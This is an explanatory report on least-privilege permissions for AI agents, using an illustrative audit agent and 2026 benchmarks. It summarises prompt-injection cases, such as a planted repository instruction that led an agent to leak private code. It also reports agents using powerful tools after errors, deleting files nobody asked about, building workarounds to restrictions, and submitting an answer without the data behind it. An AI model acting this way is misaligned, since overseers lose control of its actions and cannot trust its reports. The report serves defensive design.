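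Users see fewer prompts if they approve a plan instead of each step, or if the agent can act freely inside a sandbox, a closed environment where it can do little harm. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut prompts in its coding agent by 84% with sandboxing, though this works only if somebody has set up the sandbox correctly. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that in commercial products the only alternative to constant prompts is often a model that reviews the requests, and users may have little control over that model.

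Much of the case for broad grants is based on general assistants, whose next task is hard to predict. In an example from Parkinson and colleagues, a coding assistant summarizes one project's open issues and then has to fix a failing build. A grant limited to what the first task needs would prevent the assistant from doing the second.

The audit plan removes most of that uncertainty. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's task arrives as text, so a system can work out the permissions when someone assigns the task. The audit team can do this weeks ahead and have people check the result. Xu found that granting access in stages rarely leaves an agent with more access than the whole job needs, at least on Google's services.

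The narrow schedule will sometimes withhold access the agent needs. On day 10, for example, an accountant might answer a question by citing a rebate agreement that the release program never copied, but the document folder closed the day before. The agent should record the gap and continue with other tests. The head of internal audit can then open the folder for one more day, which brings the total to 82 permission-days, or ask a human auditor to read the agreement. Leaving all nine permissions on for the whole run would avoid the delay, but it would bring the total to 135 permission-days and let the agent submit a report while it was still reading suppliers' invoices.

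The team should count how often such gaps occur and how many hours each one takes up. If the folder has to be reopened every quarter, the head can approve a longer document stage before the next run.

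## How the first grant becomes wider than the task

The nine permissions and their schedule are what a careful team would arrive at by working from the audit plan. A team in a hurry may begin with something wider, and even a narrow grant can widen later. In the set notation above, T is the set of operations the task needs and A(F) is everything the grant allows. The excess is the part of A(F) that lies outside T:

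excess = A(F) − T

Excess access grows when someone widens the grant or when the task shrinks, for example when a pilot ends and nobody removes the access it needed. The excess on the account's first day tends to come from the administrator who set it up. Later excess usually comes from engineers and managers who are solving a problem on a busy day and may never have seen the original grant.

### Excess on the first day

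Vendors write ready-made roles before they know what any customer will do with them, so they group operations by product or job title. An administrator picks the smallest role that covers the task, and the agent also gets every other permission in that role. A single permission can be just as broad. Longo, Verna and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Permissions*, describe Mindomo, a mind-mapping app for Microsoft 365 that requests `Files.ReadWrite.All`. The app needs to save mind maps, but this permission covers every file in the organization.

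Borrowed credentials are wider still, because an agent that logs in as a person can do everything that person can. In the example from Parkinson and colleagues, the coding assistant works on GitHub, a site that hosts code, and needs only two read-only tools to summarize the open issues in one repository (a project's store of code). If the user gives it an older type of personal token with the `repo` scope, it gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can access. They cite a 2025 report of an attack on this setup. An instruction planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. A token that could only read the public repository would have prevented the attack. For the audit agent, the equivalent mistake would be using the login of the head of internal audit, who can see nearly everything.

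Cloud platforms also supply accounts by default. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running AI systems (The Hacker News, 2026). An agent deployed there ran under a Google-managed account unless the customer supplied another. Unit 42's *Double Agents* describes how the researchers gave an agent a tool that requested the account's credentials from the platform's metadata service, an internal address where software looks up its own settings and credentials. With those credentials, they could read all the data in every storage bucket in the customer's project, whatever the agent was for.

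The account's token also had OAuth scopes for Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, and customers could not edit these scopes. The scopes gave no access because the account had no roles in those services, but they would not have blocked access if an administrator had later granted a role by mistake.

Unit 42 deployed a deliberately malicious agent in its own test environment, so the test shows what the defaults allowed, not that a real theft occurred. Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells protection against such attacks. According to Unit 42, Google has since changed the deployment process, documented the accounts more clearly and recommended that customers supply their own service account.

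A default account with wide permissions is dangerous even if the agent is harmless, because other people may be able to take over the account. *Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026), a January post for the security vendor XM Cyber, reports two ways Vertex AI's default settings let users with few permissions gain the wider permissions of Google's managed accounts.

Administrators also grant permissions because the agent might need them, and nobody complains about an unnecessary one. AWS warns against broad policies granted for convenience, such as `s3:*`, which allows every operation in S3. If the audit agent's identity were in the same AWS account as the workpapers bucket, `s3:*` could let the agent replace the bucket policy that stops it from overwriting files.

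### Excess that builds up later

An access error can lead an engineer to grant more access than the task needs. The error message identifies the operation that failed, but not the narrowest permission that would allow it. An engineer who grants only that operation may soon face another error, whereas a broad grant will almost certainly get the job running. AWS warns against widening an agent's permissions after an error without first investigating whether the request was legitimate, and notes that teams never revoke many of these grants. The investigation matters more for an agent than for a script because a planted instruction may have caused the request, in which case granting the permission could complete the attack.

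New duties widen a grant more openly. In the scenario from Microsoft, the team later asks the agent with the broad "Reader" role to fix the problems it finds, which requires write access. Instead of redesigning the role, the team grants something broader than intended and moves on. Microsoft calls this kind of growth "quiet, incremental, and rarely revisited". Because the agent needs some of the new access, the excess is harder to notice than a grant that is plainly a mistake.

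The permissions of an agent's tools can widen in the same way. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to systems that use the Model Context Protocol, describes developers who request more scopes for each new feature but never give any up when they retire a feature. Skills, packages of instructions and sometimes code that people add to an agent, can also lead it to use more of its existing grant than the task needs. *SkillScope* (2026) found over-privileged actions in thousands of published skills, and the main source was the skills' written instructions.

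When users choose "Always Allow", or approve each request out of habit, without checking what they are authorizing, the agent's effective permissions gradually expand beyond what the users originally intended. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) calls this "consent erosion".

Access granted for a pilot stays in place because the pilot succeeded. According to Microsoft, the fastest way to create long-term risk is to grant a broad owner or administrator role to unblock a pilot and never revisit it once the workflow "works". The pilot's keys can also outlast it, because deleting them might break something.

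A grant can also become more dangerous without changing. In the procurement scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies, the company checks the agent's permissions only at deployment. Other agents later start relying on the procurement agent's outputs and trusting its actions, so an attacker who controls it can do more harm than the original review would have considered.

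The agencies' scenario of a customer support agent shows how an authorization decision can become outdated within a single program. The company adds an outside scheduling component without a thorough review and gives it broad access at start-up. Because the agent keeps relying on stored authorization decisions, an attacker who takes over the component can use account-management functions that should require a new check for every request. The attacker then moves to neighboring agents that handle billing and refunds.

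### Four steps to an audit agent that can post entries

Suppose the manufacturer had skipped the audit plan and set up its agent quickly. Its data warehouse has 400 tables, and the audit tests need 12 of them. These counts, like the others, are illustrative.

For the pilot, an administrator gives the account the "finance reader" role that the company's analysts already use. This takes a minute, whereas writing the views would take several days. The role covers 60 tables, including payroll and the supplier master file, so the account can now read every employee's salary and every supplier's bank details. It cannot change them, but a criminal who knew a supplier's account number and latest invoices could write a convincing letter asking the company to pay into a new account.

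The administrator could have prevented this by listing the data that each audit test uses and granting access to only that data. Once the agent passes its pilot with the wider role, nobody will have a pressing reason to review the role, even if the administrator planned to narrow it after the pilot.

In January, the agent audits the fourth quarter. At 11 p.m. on day 6 it tries to read the list of adjustments that accountants made in the software that combines the subsidiaries' accounts. The finance-reader role doesn't cover that list, so the query fails. The engineer on call wants the run to finish on time and enters the first of these commands, when the test needed only the second:

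```sql
-- What the engineer ran
GRANT pg_read_all_data TO audit_agent;

-- What the test needed
GRANT SELECT ON audit_consolidation_adjustments TO audit_agent;
```

`pg_read_all_data` is a built-in PostgreSQL role that lets an account read every table, including future ones. Row policies still apply, but in this scenario nobody has written any. The account can now read all 400 tables, which include sales forecasts, legal settlements and the costs of unreleased products.

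The narrow command is a little harder to use than it looks, because somebody has to write the view first. A pilot on an old fourth quarter would have shown months earlier that the view was needed. Without a pilot, a rule that on-call engineers may grant access only to the table named in the error, with an end date, would have limited the damage to one table for a few days.

In April, the agent's report lists 30 misposted entries, and the accounting manager asks whether the agent could correct them itself. The agent has had no access to the live accounting system until now, so an administrator gives it the system's posting role. The agent can then post any amount to any ledger account, because the role isn't limited to corrections. An instruction hidden in an invoice could therefore lead it to change the company's books. The agent would also be auditing its own entries, which violates separation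 of duties.

The company could have prevented this by treating the new duty as a new task with its own grant. The heads of internal audit and security would then have had to approve that grant, and they could have cited the list of forbidden writes. Accountants could have posted the corrections from the agent's proposals instead.

Meanwhile, the key from the pilot still works. A developer created it so that a test script could log in as the agent, and the script is still in a shared folder. The live agent uses short-lived credentials, so nobody has needed the key or thought about it since the pilot.

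The key identifies the account, and each system looks up the account's current permissions when a request arrives. A key that opened 60 tables when the developer created it now lets its holder read all 400 and post journal entries. Anyone who finds the script can use the key on any of the 76 days a quarter when the agent is idle, and the logs will show the agent's name.

An expiry date on the key would have prevented this. A separate account for the pilot would have been safer still, because a forgotten key would then have exposed only the data the pilot could access. Microsoft's advice to keep an agent's identity stable weighs against separate accounts, but the company would lose little useful history, because a pilot on old data produces no audit evidence.

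Each of these decisions solved a real problem, and nobody who made them had to review the account's total access. If the company could reverse only one, it should remove the posting right, because someone who misused the account could then read the company's records but not alter its books.

### Permissions that are harmless alone

Reviewing permissions one at a time can miss the danger in a combination. Microsoft gives the example of an agent with access to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository. Each connection may look low-risk, but together they let the agent combine data across systems and take actions that nobody approved as a whole. For the audit agent, reading supplier bank details and opening tickets are each fairly safe, but with both permissions it could leak the bank details in a ticket.

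Some combinations are dangerous enough to forbid. Parkinson and colleagues adopt a rule from Meta that forbids combining sensitive data, untrusted content and external communication in one session. The rule treats the ability to make changes the same way as external communication, so the posting right breaks it. On a strict reading, saving a workpaper is also a change, so the team would have to decide which changes count. A reasonable test is whether the change could do harm before a person sees it.

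The problem is harder when several agents share systems, because a risky combination may be spread across accounts that each look fine. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, offers a way to look for such combinations before anyone deploys the agents. The method places every resource in a tree that follows the company's structure, with the whole company at the top and divisions, departments and individual resources below. The distance between two resources is:

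distance = F / 2^(2D + 1)

D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, with the whole company at depth 0. F is a number from 1 to 2 that rises with the sensitivity of the resources. Two highly sensitive resources with F = 1.75 are 0.875 apart if they share only the company, and about 0.014 apart if they share a unit three levels down.

Parisel then draws a link from one agent to another if the first can write something that the second can read, or if the two can communicate directly. For a link through a shared resource, the method takes the greatest distance between anything the first agent can write and anything the second can read, and keeps the link only if that distance reaches a threshold the company has chosen. For agents that communicate directly, it considers everything either agent can do. An agent's "effective autonomy" is everything it can do plus everything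 that agents reachable through these links can do.

The method looks for three risky combinations:

- An agent that can approve another agent's access can also influence that agent.
- An agent can influence the agent that approves its access.
- An agent can influence another, and through their links they reach two areas that company policy keeps apart.

Suppose the manufacturer's accounting department deploys an agent that reads correction tickets and posts the entries. The audit agent has no posting right, but it can write tickets that the posting agent reads. If internal audit and finance are separate branches directly below the company, the audit agent's workpapers and the ledger are 0.875 apart. That exceeds the threshold of about 0.219 in Parisel's worked example, so the link counts. The audit agent's effective autonomy now includes posting, although nobody granted it. Company policy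 keeps auditing and posting apart, so this is the third combination in the list. The company could fix this by having an accountant review each ticket before anyone posts the entry.

Parisel would also require the company to authorize every link explicitly and to limit how far apart the resources within one agent's effective autonomy can be. One agent in the example exceeds that limit without any links, because it can write audit evidence and read legal records in another division.

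The method is meant to be cautious. It links two agents if one could influence the other, whether or not it ever has or any particular instruction would get through. Parisel presents no measurements of real companies, so there is no evidence yet on how many of the warnings would be useful.

The method can also miss some of the combinations that matter most in accounting. In Parisel's example, one agent writes the evidence that a second agent reads before deciding whether to approve a release to the first, so the first agent can influence its own approver. But the link reaches the threshold only because the second agent can also read a deployment policy in the engineering division. Without that unrelated permission, the greatest distance would be about 0.055, and the method would drop the link.

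Many accounting frauds happen inside one department, where the person who enters a supplier's invoice also approves its payment. Two agents that split this work would be close together in the tree, so a threshold set to catch links between divisions would miss them. The manufacturer could use a much lower threshold for finance, though its staff would then have more links to review.

### How much access goes unused

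Parkinson and colleagues, writing in October 2026, use two figures to illustrate how rarely organizations achieve least privilege. Cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions, and 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows were over-privileged. Both figures are several years old, and neither comes from a study of AI agents.

The 1% figure comes from Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*, announced on the company's blog (Simons, 2023). The report draws on more than 500 risk assessments of customers' cloud systems. These customers were not a random sample, and Microsoft used the results to promote its own product for managing permissions.

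Microsoft's counting method also helps explain the low figure. The main cloud platforms together offered more than 40,000 permissions, so an administrator who held all of them and used 400 would have used 1%. Over half of the identities held every permission, and over 60% had used none of theirs in the past 90 days. Microsoft reported that software identities, which are closer to an agent's service account, used less than 5% of their permissions and that over 80% of these identities were inactive.

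The report found that over 60% of projects on Google's cloud had service accounts with the broad Owner or Editor roles, either granted directly or inherited from a higher level. More than half of organizations had service account keys that they did not replace regularly. These findings match the stock role and the forgotten key in the audit example.

Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* put the figure at 2%, based on 209 million identities its product found in customers' clouds in 2023. The change from 1% to 2% doesn't show that companies improved, because the customers may have differed and the number of available permissions had grown to 51,000.

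The percentage of permissions used is a poor measure of danger. After the January access error, the audit agent can read 400 tables but needs only 12 of them, or 3%. The posting right added in April hardly changes that percentage, although it is by far the most dangerous permission on the account.

The 99.8% figure comes from Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows*. A workflow is a set of automated steps, such as testing new code, that GitHub runs for a project. The researchers examined the 447,238 workflow files in 213,854 repositories, which they found using records of GitHub activity from 2019 to July 2021. By default, a workflow could read from and write to its repository. Only about 900 of the files, or 0.2%, contained the setting that changes this, and 62% of those chose read-only access.

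The 99.8% is therefore the share of workflows whose developers left the default alone. Koishybayev and colleagues did not check whether each workflow needed to write. Some workflows probably did, because the method mostly found repositories where workflows had interacted with the repository or GitHub's systems. GitHub also introduced the setting only in 2021, so developers had had little time to use it. The figure overstates over-privilege, but it is very good evidence that hardly anyone changes a default.

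In February 2023, GitHub made read-only access the default for new organizations but left existing ones unchanged (GitHub, 2023). That June, GitHub (2023) reported that a significant number of workflows still had full write access through default settings without needing it. When a safer default applies only to new accounts, someone still has to narrow the access of existing ones.

More recent studies try to compare software's permissions with its purpose. Longo and colleagues found 8,232 add-ins in Microsoft's marketplace in September 2025. Even after combining several sources, they found both a description and a permissions list for only 1,069 apps. They sorted these into 24 topics by description and used three statistical methods to find apps whose permissions were unusual for their topic. All three methods flagged 139 apps, or 13%.

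Some of those apps had permissions that are hard to explain. The project management app monday.com requested permission to change how every user in the organization authenticates. Officely, a desk-booking app, could delete any chat message in the organization.

However, an unusual set of permissions is not always excessive. Longo and colleagues examined eight flagged apps by hand and concluded that six had excessive or hard-to-justify permissions, but their descriptions support this for only four. Two of the others stood out because they used narrow permissions, which are rare. The method can also miss excess that is common to a whole topic. For example, many notification apps can read Teams conversations, so another that can do so looks normal. A finance team comparing the audit agent with other finance software could miss excess in the same way.

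Serverless applications run on a cloud provider's machines only when something triggers them. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) compared the permissions developers wrote for these applications with the permissions the applications need. It found that 18.8% of the applications had unnecessary permissions that could let them gain further access, and that 12 had unused permissions that could help an attacker avoid detection.

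Counting dangerous permissions this way is more informative than calculating the share of permissions that go unused. The manufacturer could count how many of its six forbidden writes the account can perform. In the example, that count is zero until April, when the accounting manager's request raises it to one.

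## How agents behave with more permissions than they need, and with fewer

Experiments published in 2026 show that agents use unnecessary permissions in ordinary work, especially when something fails or a request is vague. Spare permissions are therefore a risk even if a company trusts its model and no attacker uses prompt injection or stolen keys. An audit agent, for example, might open payroll records it doesn't need if its account has access to them. Most of the evidence comes from coding tasks, and much of the rest from simulated tools, so it is a better guide to what triggers this behavior than to how often an audit agent would do it.

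### Choosing a stronger tool than the task needs

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, a benchmark that measures whether agents choose tools with more power than a task needs. Each of its 544 scenarios has a task and six simulated tools, any of which can complete the task alone. Three are ordinary tools, and the other three are more powerful than necessary, for example because they use administrator rights or skip an approval step. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that the ordinary tools were sufficient.

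The first call to each ordinary tool returns a temporary error, such as a lost connection, and the second succeeds. The powerful tools work immediately. Yang and colleagues counted a run as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool within five turns, before it had tried all three ordinary ones.

Six of the eleven models used a more powerful tool than the task needed in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Errors made this behavior more likely, even in the models with low rates. GPT-5.2 went straight to a powerful tool in 5 of its 53 over-privileged runs, tried one ordinary tool first in 13, and tried two first in 35.

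*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) reports an October run of all 544 of the benchmark's scenarios on eight models, which found that the benchmark's count misses many avoidable cases. An agent passes if it tries each ordinary tool once before using a powerful one, even though any of the ordinary tools would have worked on a second try. Kimi K2.5 was over-privileged in 18.0% of scenarios by the benchmark's definition, but it used a powerful tool at some point in 87.3%. Two smaller Qwen models were also tested without the tool errors, and they used powerful tools in only 8.1% and 6.1% of scenarios.

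An audit agent will often hit temporary errors because a data warehouse is busy after a quarter closes. Suppose the agent is using the yes/no column to find suppliers who share a bank account with an employee, and the query times out. If its account also has the `pg_read_all_data` role, which gives it read access to every table, it could read both lists of account numbers and compare them itself. It would finish the test, but the workpaper might not mention that it had read every employee's bank details. With the narrow grant, it could only retry the query or report the problem.

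Ordinary software can make the agent less likely to try to work around a failed query. The program that sends the agent's queries can retry a timed-out query several times before reporting a failure to the model. It should pass on a permission refusal at once, with a message that retrying won't help and that the agent should record the gap.

### What instructions, labels and training change

A company could instead tell the agent to prefer less powerful tools. Parkinson and colleagues tested an instruction to do this and to retry at the same privilege level after a failure. Separately, they labeled each tool's description with its class (read, write or administer) and a privilege rating from 1 to 10. Nothing enforced the instruction or the labels. The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-397B, the model whose safe completions rose most.

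| What the model received | Used a powerful tool before trying all ordinary ones | Used a powerful tool at any point | Finished without a powerful tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

Labels alone halved the benchmark's measure, but they mostly made the model try the ordinary tools first and hardly changed how often it ended up using a powerful one. The instruction did more, probably because it included the advice to retry. Even with both the labels and the instruction, the model used a powerful tool in 39.3% of scenarios, none of which required one.

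The content of the labels mattered. When the researchers labeled tools with response times instead, over-privileged choices did not fall significantly on any model and rose significantly on two. But the labels in the main test were unrealistically good, since their costs perfectly separated ordinary from powerful tools in every scenario. In a smaller test on two models, most of the benefit remained after the researchers replaced 30% of the costs with random numbers. This is reassuring about honest mistakes, but it also suggests that a model may follow a wrong label. The manufacturer's security team should therefore write the labels itself rather than accept them from the tool's supplier.

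Caution can also keep an agent from finishing its tasks. With no help, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a powerful tool in only 7.9% of scenarios, but it completed only 19.9% of the tasks. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. The instruction raised completion to 32.0%. If an auditor has to fail, it is better for it to stop and report the errors, but an agent that stopped at every timeout would not finish the audit plan in 15 days.

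General safety training does not seem to stop agents from making over-privileged choices. Yang and colleagues trained two small models with a published method for teaching agents to refuse harmful requests. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, saw its score on a test of harmful behavior fall from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. This may be because the training taught the model to recognize harmful requests, and none of the requests in ToolPrivBench is harmful.

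Training that targets privilege use works better. Yang and colleagues rewarded models for finishing with ordinary tools and penalized them for using a powerful one too early. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, and its scores on general tests barely changed. The training and test scenarios did not overlap but followed the same design, so the result may not carry over to other kinds of work.

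A second training study gives a reason to doubt that it would. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained a small model on 1,500 tasks in which its commands had real effects inside a closed environment. Each task limited six kinds of authority, such as writing, reading secrets and reaching outside systems, and the model lost reward for exceeding any limit. On 500 new tasks of the same kind, the share of runs it finished without exceeding a limit rose from 64.4% to 98.5%.

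The same training made almost no difference on ToolPrivBench, where the model was over-privileged in 45.2% of scenarios before training and 45.0% after. Another 400 training tasks, half of them modeled on ToolPrivBench, lowered the rate to 38.1%, or 26.7% with a least-privilege instruction. Tu and Tu also selected the best of three training runs, and the other two did noticeably worse on the tasks used to choose between them. Even if a vendor says it has trained a model to respect least privilege, the manufacturer should test the model on audit work.

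### Vague requests and written limits

Agents also overreach when nothing has failed. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on simulated email, online shopping and file management. In one test, a model read short descriptions of 20 skills and picked one for each request. In the other, it received a skill, with a full document setting out what that skill allowed, and chose tools from a list of about 60. Neither prompt mentioned least privilege.

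The models failed on 35.5% to 52.7% of the 600 requests in the first test and on 45.2% to 66.6% of the 1,543 in the second, mostly by choosing something too powerful. The second range probably overstates the danger because it includes empty or unreadable answers, which made up 22.8% of GPT-5.4's results. It also counts any tool outside the reference answer as over-privileged, even one no more powerful than the right ones.

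The effect of wording is more informative, because Li and colleagues counted failures the same way throughout. In the second test, failure rates ranged from 4.5% to 50.9% when the request made the right tools obvious, and from 75.0% to 97.8% when a broader tool was more convenient because it needed fewer details. Rates were nearly as high when a request came close to the limit of what the skill allowed.

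These results seem to conflict with Xu's, in which models picked a minimal grant 99% of the time. This may be because Xu asked for the grant with the least authority, whereas Li and colleagues asked only for one that would do the job. Models seem fairly good at recognizing a narrow option when asked for one, but they don't reliably look for it otherwise.

The audit plan should therefore give the agent narrow tasks. "Reconcile the September payables subledger with its control account" suggests which data to use, while "look into payables" could justify reading almost anything about suppliers. Narrow wording won't suit the work of following up an unusual figure, and the limits on the agent's account matter most there.

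### Doing more than the user asked

The agents in those tests chose more privilege than they needed for a task the user had requested. Agents also sometimes do things nobody requested. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 500 harmless coding scenarios on four agent products and six models, for about 7,500 runs. They called a run overeager if the agent changed something, or read something sensitive, outside what the user had authorized.

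In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are obvious rubbish, but one is an old settings file with the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four products deleted the settings file. The task looks complete afterwards, so the agent would pass an ordinary test of its ability.

The software around the model made more difference than the model itself. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was overeager in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but only 1.1% in OpenHands. Qu and colleagues attribute the lower rate to OpenHands' practice of asking before it continues. The true rates may be lower, because when a person rechecked 50 runs, about a quarter of those the automatic judge had flagged were not overeager.

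Claude Code was overeager less often when the request stated what the user had authorized. In 76 paired scenarios, it was overeager in 0.0% to 3.9% of runs with that statement and 15.8% to 21.1% without it, depending on the model. However, the researchers had chosen those scenarios by hand, and when they varied several other features at the same time, the effect for one model shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6.

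*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found similar behavior in routine coding work. In file management tasks with GPT-5, the agent OpenHands deleted files without being told to in 16.5% of cases, and another agent, smolagents, did so in 24.0%. The paper concludes that better prompts alone would not fix this, because the agents misuse the tools they have. Combining guidelines with purpose-built tools reduced misbehavior by 32% for OpenHands and 52% for smolagents.

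Audit language could also lead an agent to do more than anyone intended. When auditors "clear" an exception, they find an acceptable explanation for it. An agent told to clear the exceptions in payables could reasonably think it should correct the entries, and it may do so if its account can post. If it has only the three permitted writes, the worst it could do is write a confusing workpaper or ticket, or a mistaken draft report.

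### Letting an agent draft its own permission request

An agent that knows its task might seem well placed to list the permissions it needs. Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, tested this with 120 tasks carried out by typing commands. A model received the task and a view of the computer's files, and had to write a policy stating which files the agent could read, write or run. People had reviewed the correct permissions for each task, and programs tested whether the task still worked under the model's policy and whether attacks succeeded. (The benchmark's name is AuthBench, but *Beyond OAuth* (2026) uses the same name for an unrelated set of 734 test runs of an authorization system called PAuth.)

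The models often wrote policies that left out permissions the task required but included unnecessary or sensitive ones, so a company can't correct the drafts just by asking for more caution or less. Giving the models more time to reason didn't solve the problem either. Each model made its own kind of mistake more consistently. Some kept writing broad policies that exposed sensitive files, and others kept writing policies too narrow for the task to be completed.

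Yan and colleagues got better results by having the model work in two steps. The model first works through the task in advance and lists everything it might need. It then checks whether each item has a basis in the task and how sensitive it is. This raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that tended to be too strict, and reduced successful attacks on every model tested.

The audit agent could use the same two steps to draft a permissions request from the audit plan, but the security team should use the draft only to check its own list of permissions, never as a grant of access. The draft might include something people had forgotten, such as the year-end list of adjustments that caused the January access error. The agent should write the draft before reading any invoices or bank messages, since an instruction planted in one of them could add a permission to the request.

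Reviewers should look hardest for excess permissions, because the pilot will probably expose any that are missing. They should remove any permission that isn't tied to an audit test.

### What tighter limits cost

Restrictions can also make an agent worse at its job. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Permission Denied* using Boundary-Bench, which runs the same coding tasks under progressively tighter security policies. They tested twelve agents, each a model with its usual software, three times per task. The open policy gave the agent full administrator rights and internet access. The middle policy made it an ordinary user. The strict policy also limited it to an approved list of websites and made most of the file system read-only.

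Seven of the 89 tasks were impossible under the strict policy. The table covers the other 82 and shows cost relative to the open policy. For 50 of these, the benchmark's own solution still worked under the strict policy. The other 32 needed a different method.

| Policy | Success, all 82 tasks | Ran out of time | Cost, 50 tasks where the usual solution worked | Cost, 32 tasks needing another method |
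|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 72.5% | 12.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary user | 66.9% | 14.5% | 1.18 | 1.75 |
| Strict | 65.1% | 16.4% | 1.14 | 2.59 |

Most of the drop in success came from the 32 tasks where the strict policy blocked the normal way of doing the task. Success on these fell from 70.3% under the open policy to 54.5% under the strict one. On the other 50 tasks, it fell from 73.8% to 71.8%, a difference small enough to be chance.

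Every agent succeeded less often and cost more under the strict policy than under the open one, but the size of these changes varied widely. Across all 89 tasks, Grok 4.5's success rate fell by 7.1 percentage points and its cost rose by 167%, while Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell by 18.3 points and its cost rose by 21%. Tightening the policy didn't always reduce success. Grok 4.5 scored 73.0% under the middle policy and 74.9% under the strict one, though with three runs per task the difference may be noise.

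The agents rarely gave up. In the two tasks that Davidovich and colleagues studied in detail, nearly all the extra effort went into building workarounds, such as assembling blocked software from its source code. Nobody had told the agents about the restrictions, so they discovered each one only when it blocked them. The audit agent's instructions should list what it can't access and what to do instead, which might avoid some of that effort, although Boundary-Bench did not test this.

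Permissions fitted to the audit should interfere with the agent's work less than these figures suggest. Davidovich and colleagues applied one general policy to every task and deliberately did not add the websites that particular tasks needed, whereas the manufacturer is starting from its tests. It can also predict most of the problems, as the researchers did by replaying known solutions. Before each audit run, a script could log in with the agent's permissions and repeat the queries from the previous quarter's workpapers. If a query fails or returns fewer rows than expected, the test that relies on it needs attention.

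One result from Boundary-Bench is more worrying for an audit. A task required the agent to download a dataset and count its tokens, the small units of text that models process. In one run under the strict policy, the download failed and the agent never obtained the data, but it still submitted the exact count. The benchmark marked the run as a success because it checked only the answer. The model may have memorized the count from its training data, but the researchers couldn't establish how it produced the answer.

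An audit agent that can't read a bank statement could copy a plausible balance from the ledger it is supposed to be checking. The head of internal audit should therefore require every figure in a workpaper to carry a reference to the query that produced it. A script can then confirm from the warehouse's log that the query ran and returned rows. *Partial Evidence Bench* (Tallam, 2026) is a benchmark for the broader problem of agents that can see only the evidence their authorization allows, which is closer to the audit agent's position than any coding test.

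### Evidence from finance and database tasks

On the evidence of the few tests that cover finance and databases, models are about as likely to overreach in financial work as elsewhere. ToolPrivBench has 76 business scenarios, a category that includes finance, and 83 database scenarios. GPT-5.2 was over-privileged in 9.2% of the business scenarios and 9.6% of the database ones, compared with 9.7% overall. In the label test by Parkinson and colleagues, eight models with no help averaged 25% for business, 29% for databases and 27% overall.

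The scenarios still differ from an audit. In one business scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager in the personnel system, and the powerful tools do it by writing directly to the database, whereas the audit agent mainly reads. The closest match is the group of 99 scenarios in which the powerful tool exposes more data than the task needs. In that group, Yang and colleagues found rates from 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 54.5% for Qwen3-8B, so the choice of model matters a great deal for reading too.

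*MasDrift* (2026) is a better pattern for an audit test, although it studies teams of agents and the audit agent works alone. Its 600 office tasks, 90 of them in finance, each provide about 11 tools. Every task combines work the agents must do with actions they must not take, and none contains hostile text.

None of these figures can be read as the audit agent's own error rate. The tests in ToolPrivBench last five turns, while an audit run lasts 15 days, and vendors have since released newer models. But a low rate would not make spare permissions safe over a whole quarter. Suppose the agent runs into 200 failures like those in ToolPrivBench, and reaches for an unnecessary permission 1.5% of the time, which was Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate in the label test. If the failures are independent, the chance that it does so at least once is:

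1 − 0.985²⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

During the pilot, the manufacturer can measure how often its own agent uses access it doesn't need when a query fails. The security team could add a table of invented salaries that no audit test needs, give the agent permission to read it, and make some of the agent's other queries time out. The database log would show how often the agent opened the table. If it never did in 300 timeouts, it would probably do so after fewer than 1% of timeouts in the long run. The team should delete the table and its permission before the first live quarter.

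## Enforcing the limits and removing unused permissions

Even a grant with no spare permissions leaves room for misuse, because the manufacturer can't set every limit it wants through account permissions. On day 6 of the audit run, for example, the storage policy lets the agent open every released document, including those for entries it isn't currently testing. Software that checks each call can set tighter limits. The security team also has to look for permissions the agent no longer needs, because they cause no errors that would prompt someone to report them.

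### Five checks on one invoice

Surapani and colleagues define least privilege for agents at five levels: which tools an agent can see, whether it needs the chosen tool for the current step, what arguments it supplies (such as a file name or an amount), what data it gets back, and what authority it passes to other agents. Suppose on day 6 the agent is tracing journal entry 18204, one of its 150 sampled entries, and calls `open_document` to fetch the supplier's invoice.

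The software around the model decides which tools the model sees. On day 6 these should include `open_document` but not the tools for creating tickets or submitting the report, because those permissions are off. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Suresh Babu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that only has to summarize an email. If the agent can't see any tools for sending, forwarding or deleting email, text planted in the message can't lead it to use them. The software also has to refuse calls to hidden tools, since a model could still produce a hidden tool's name.

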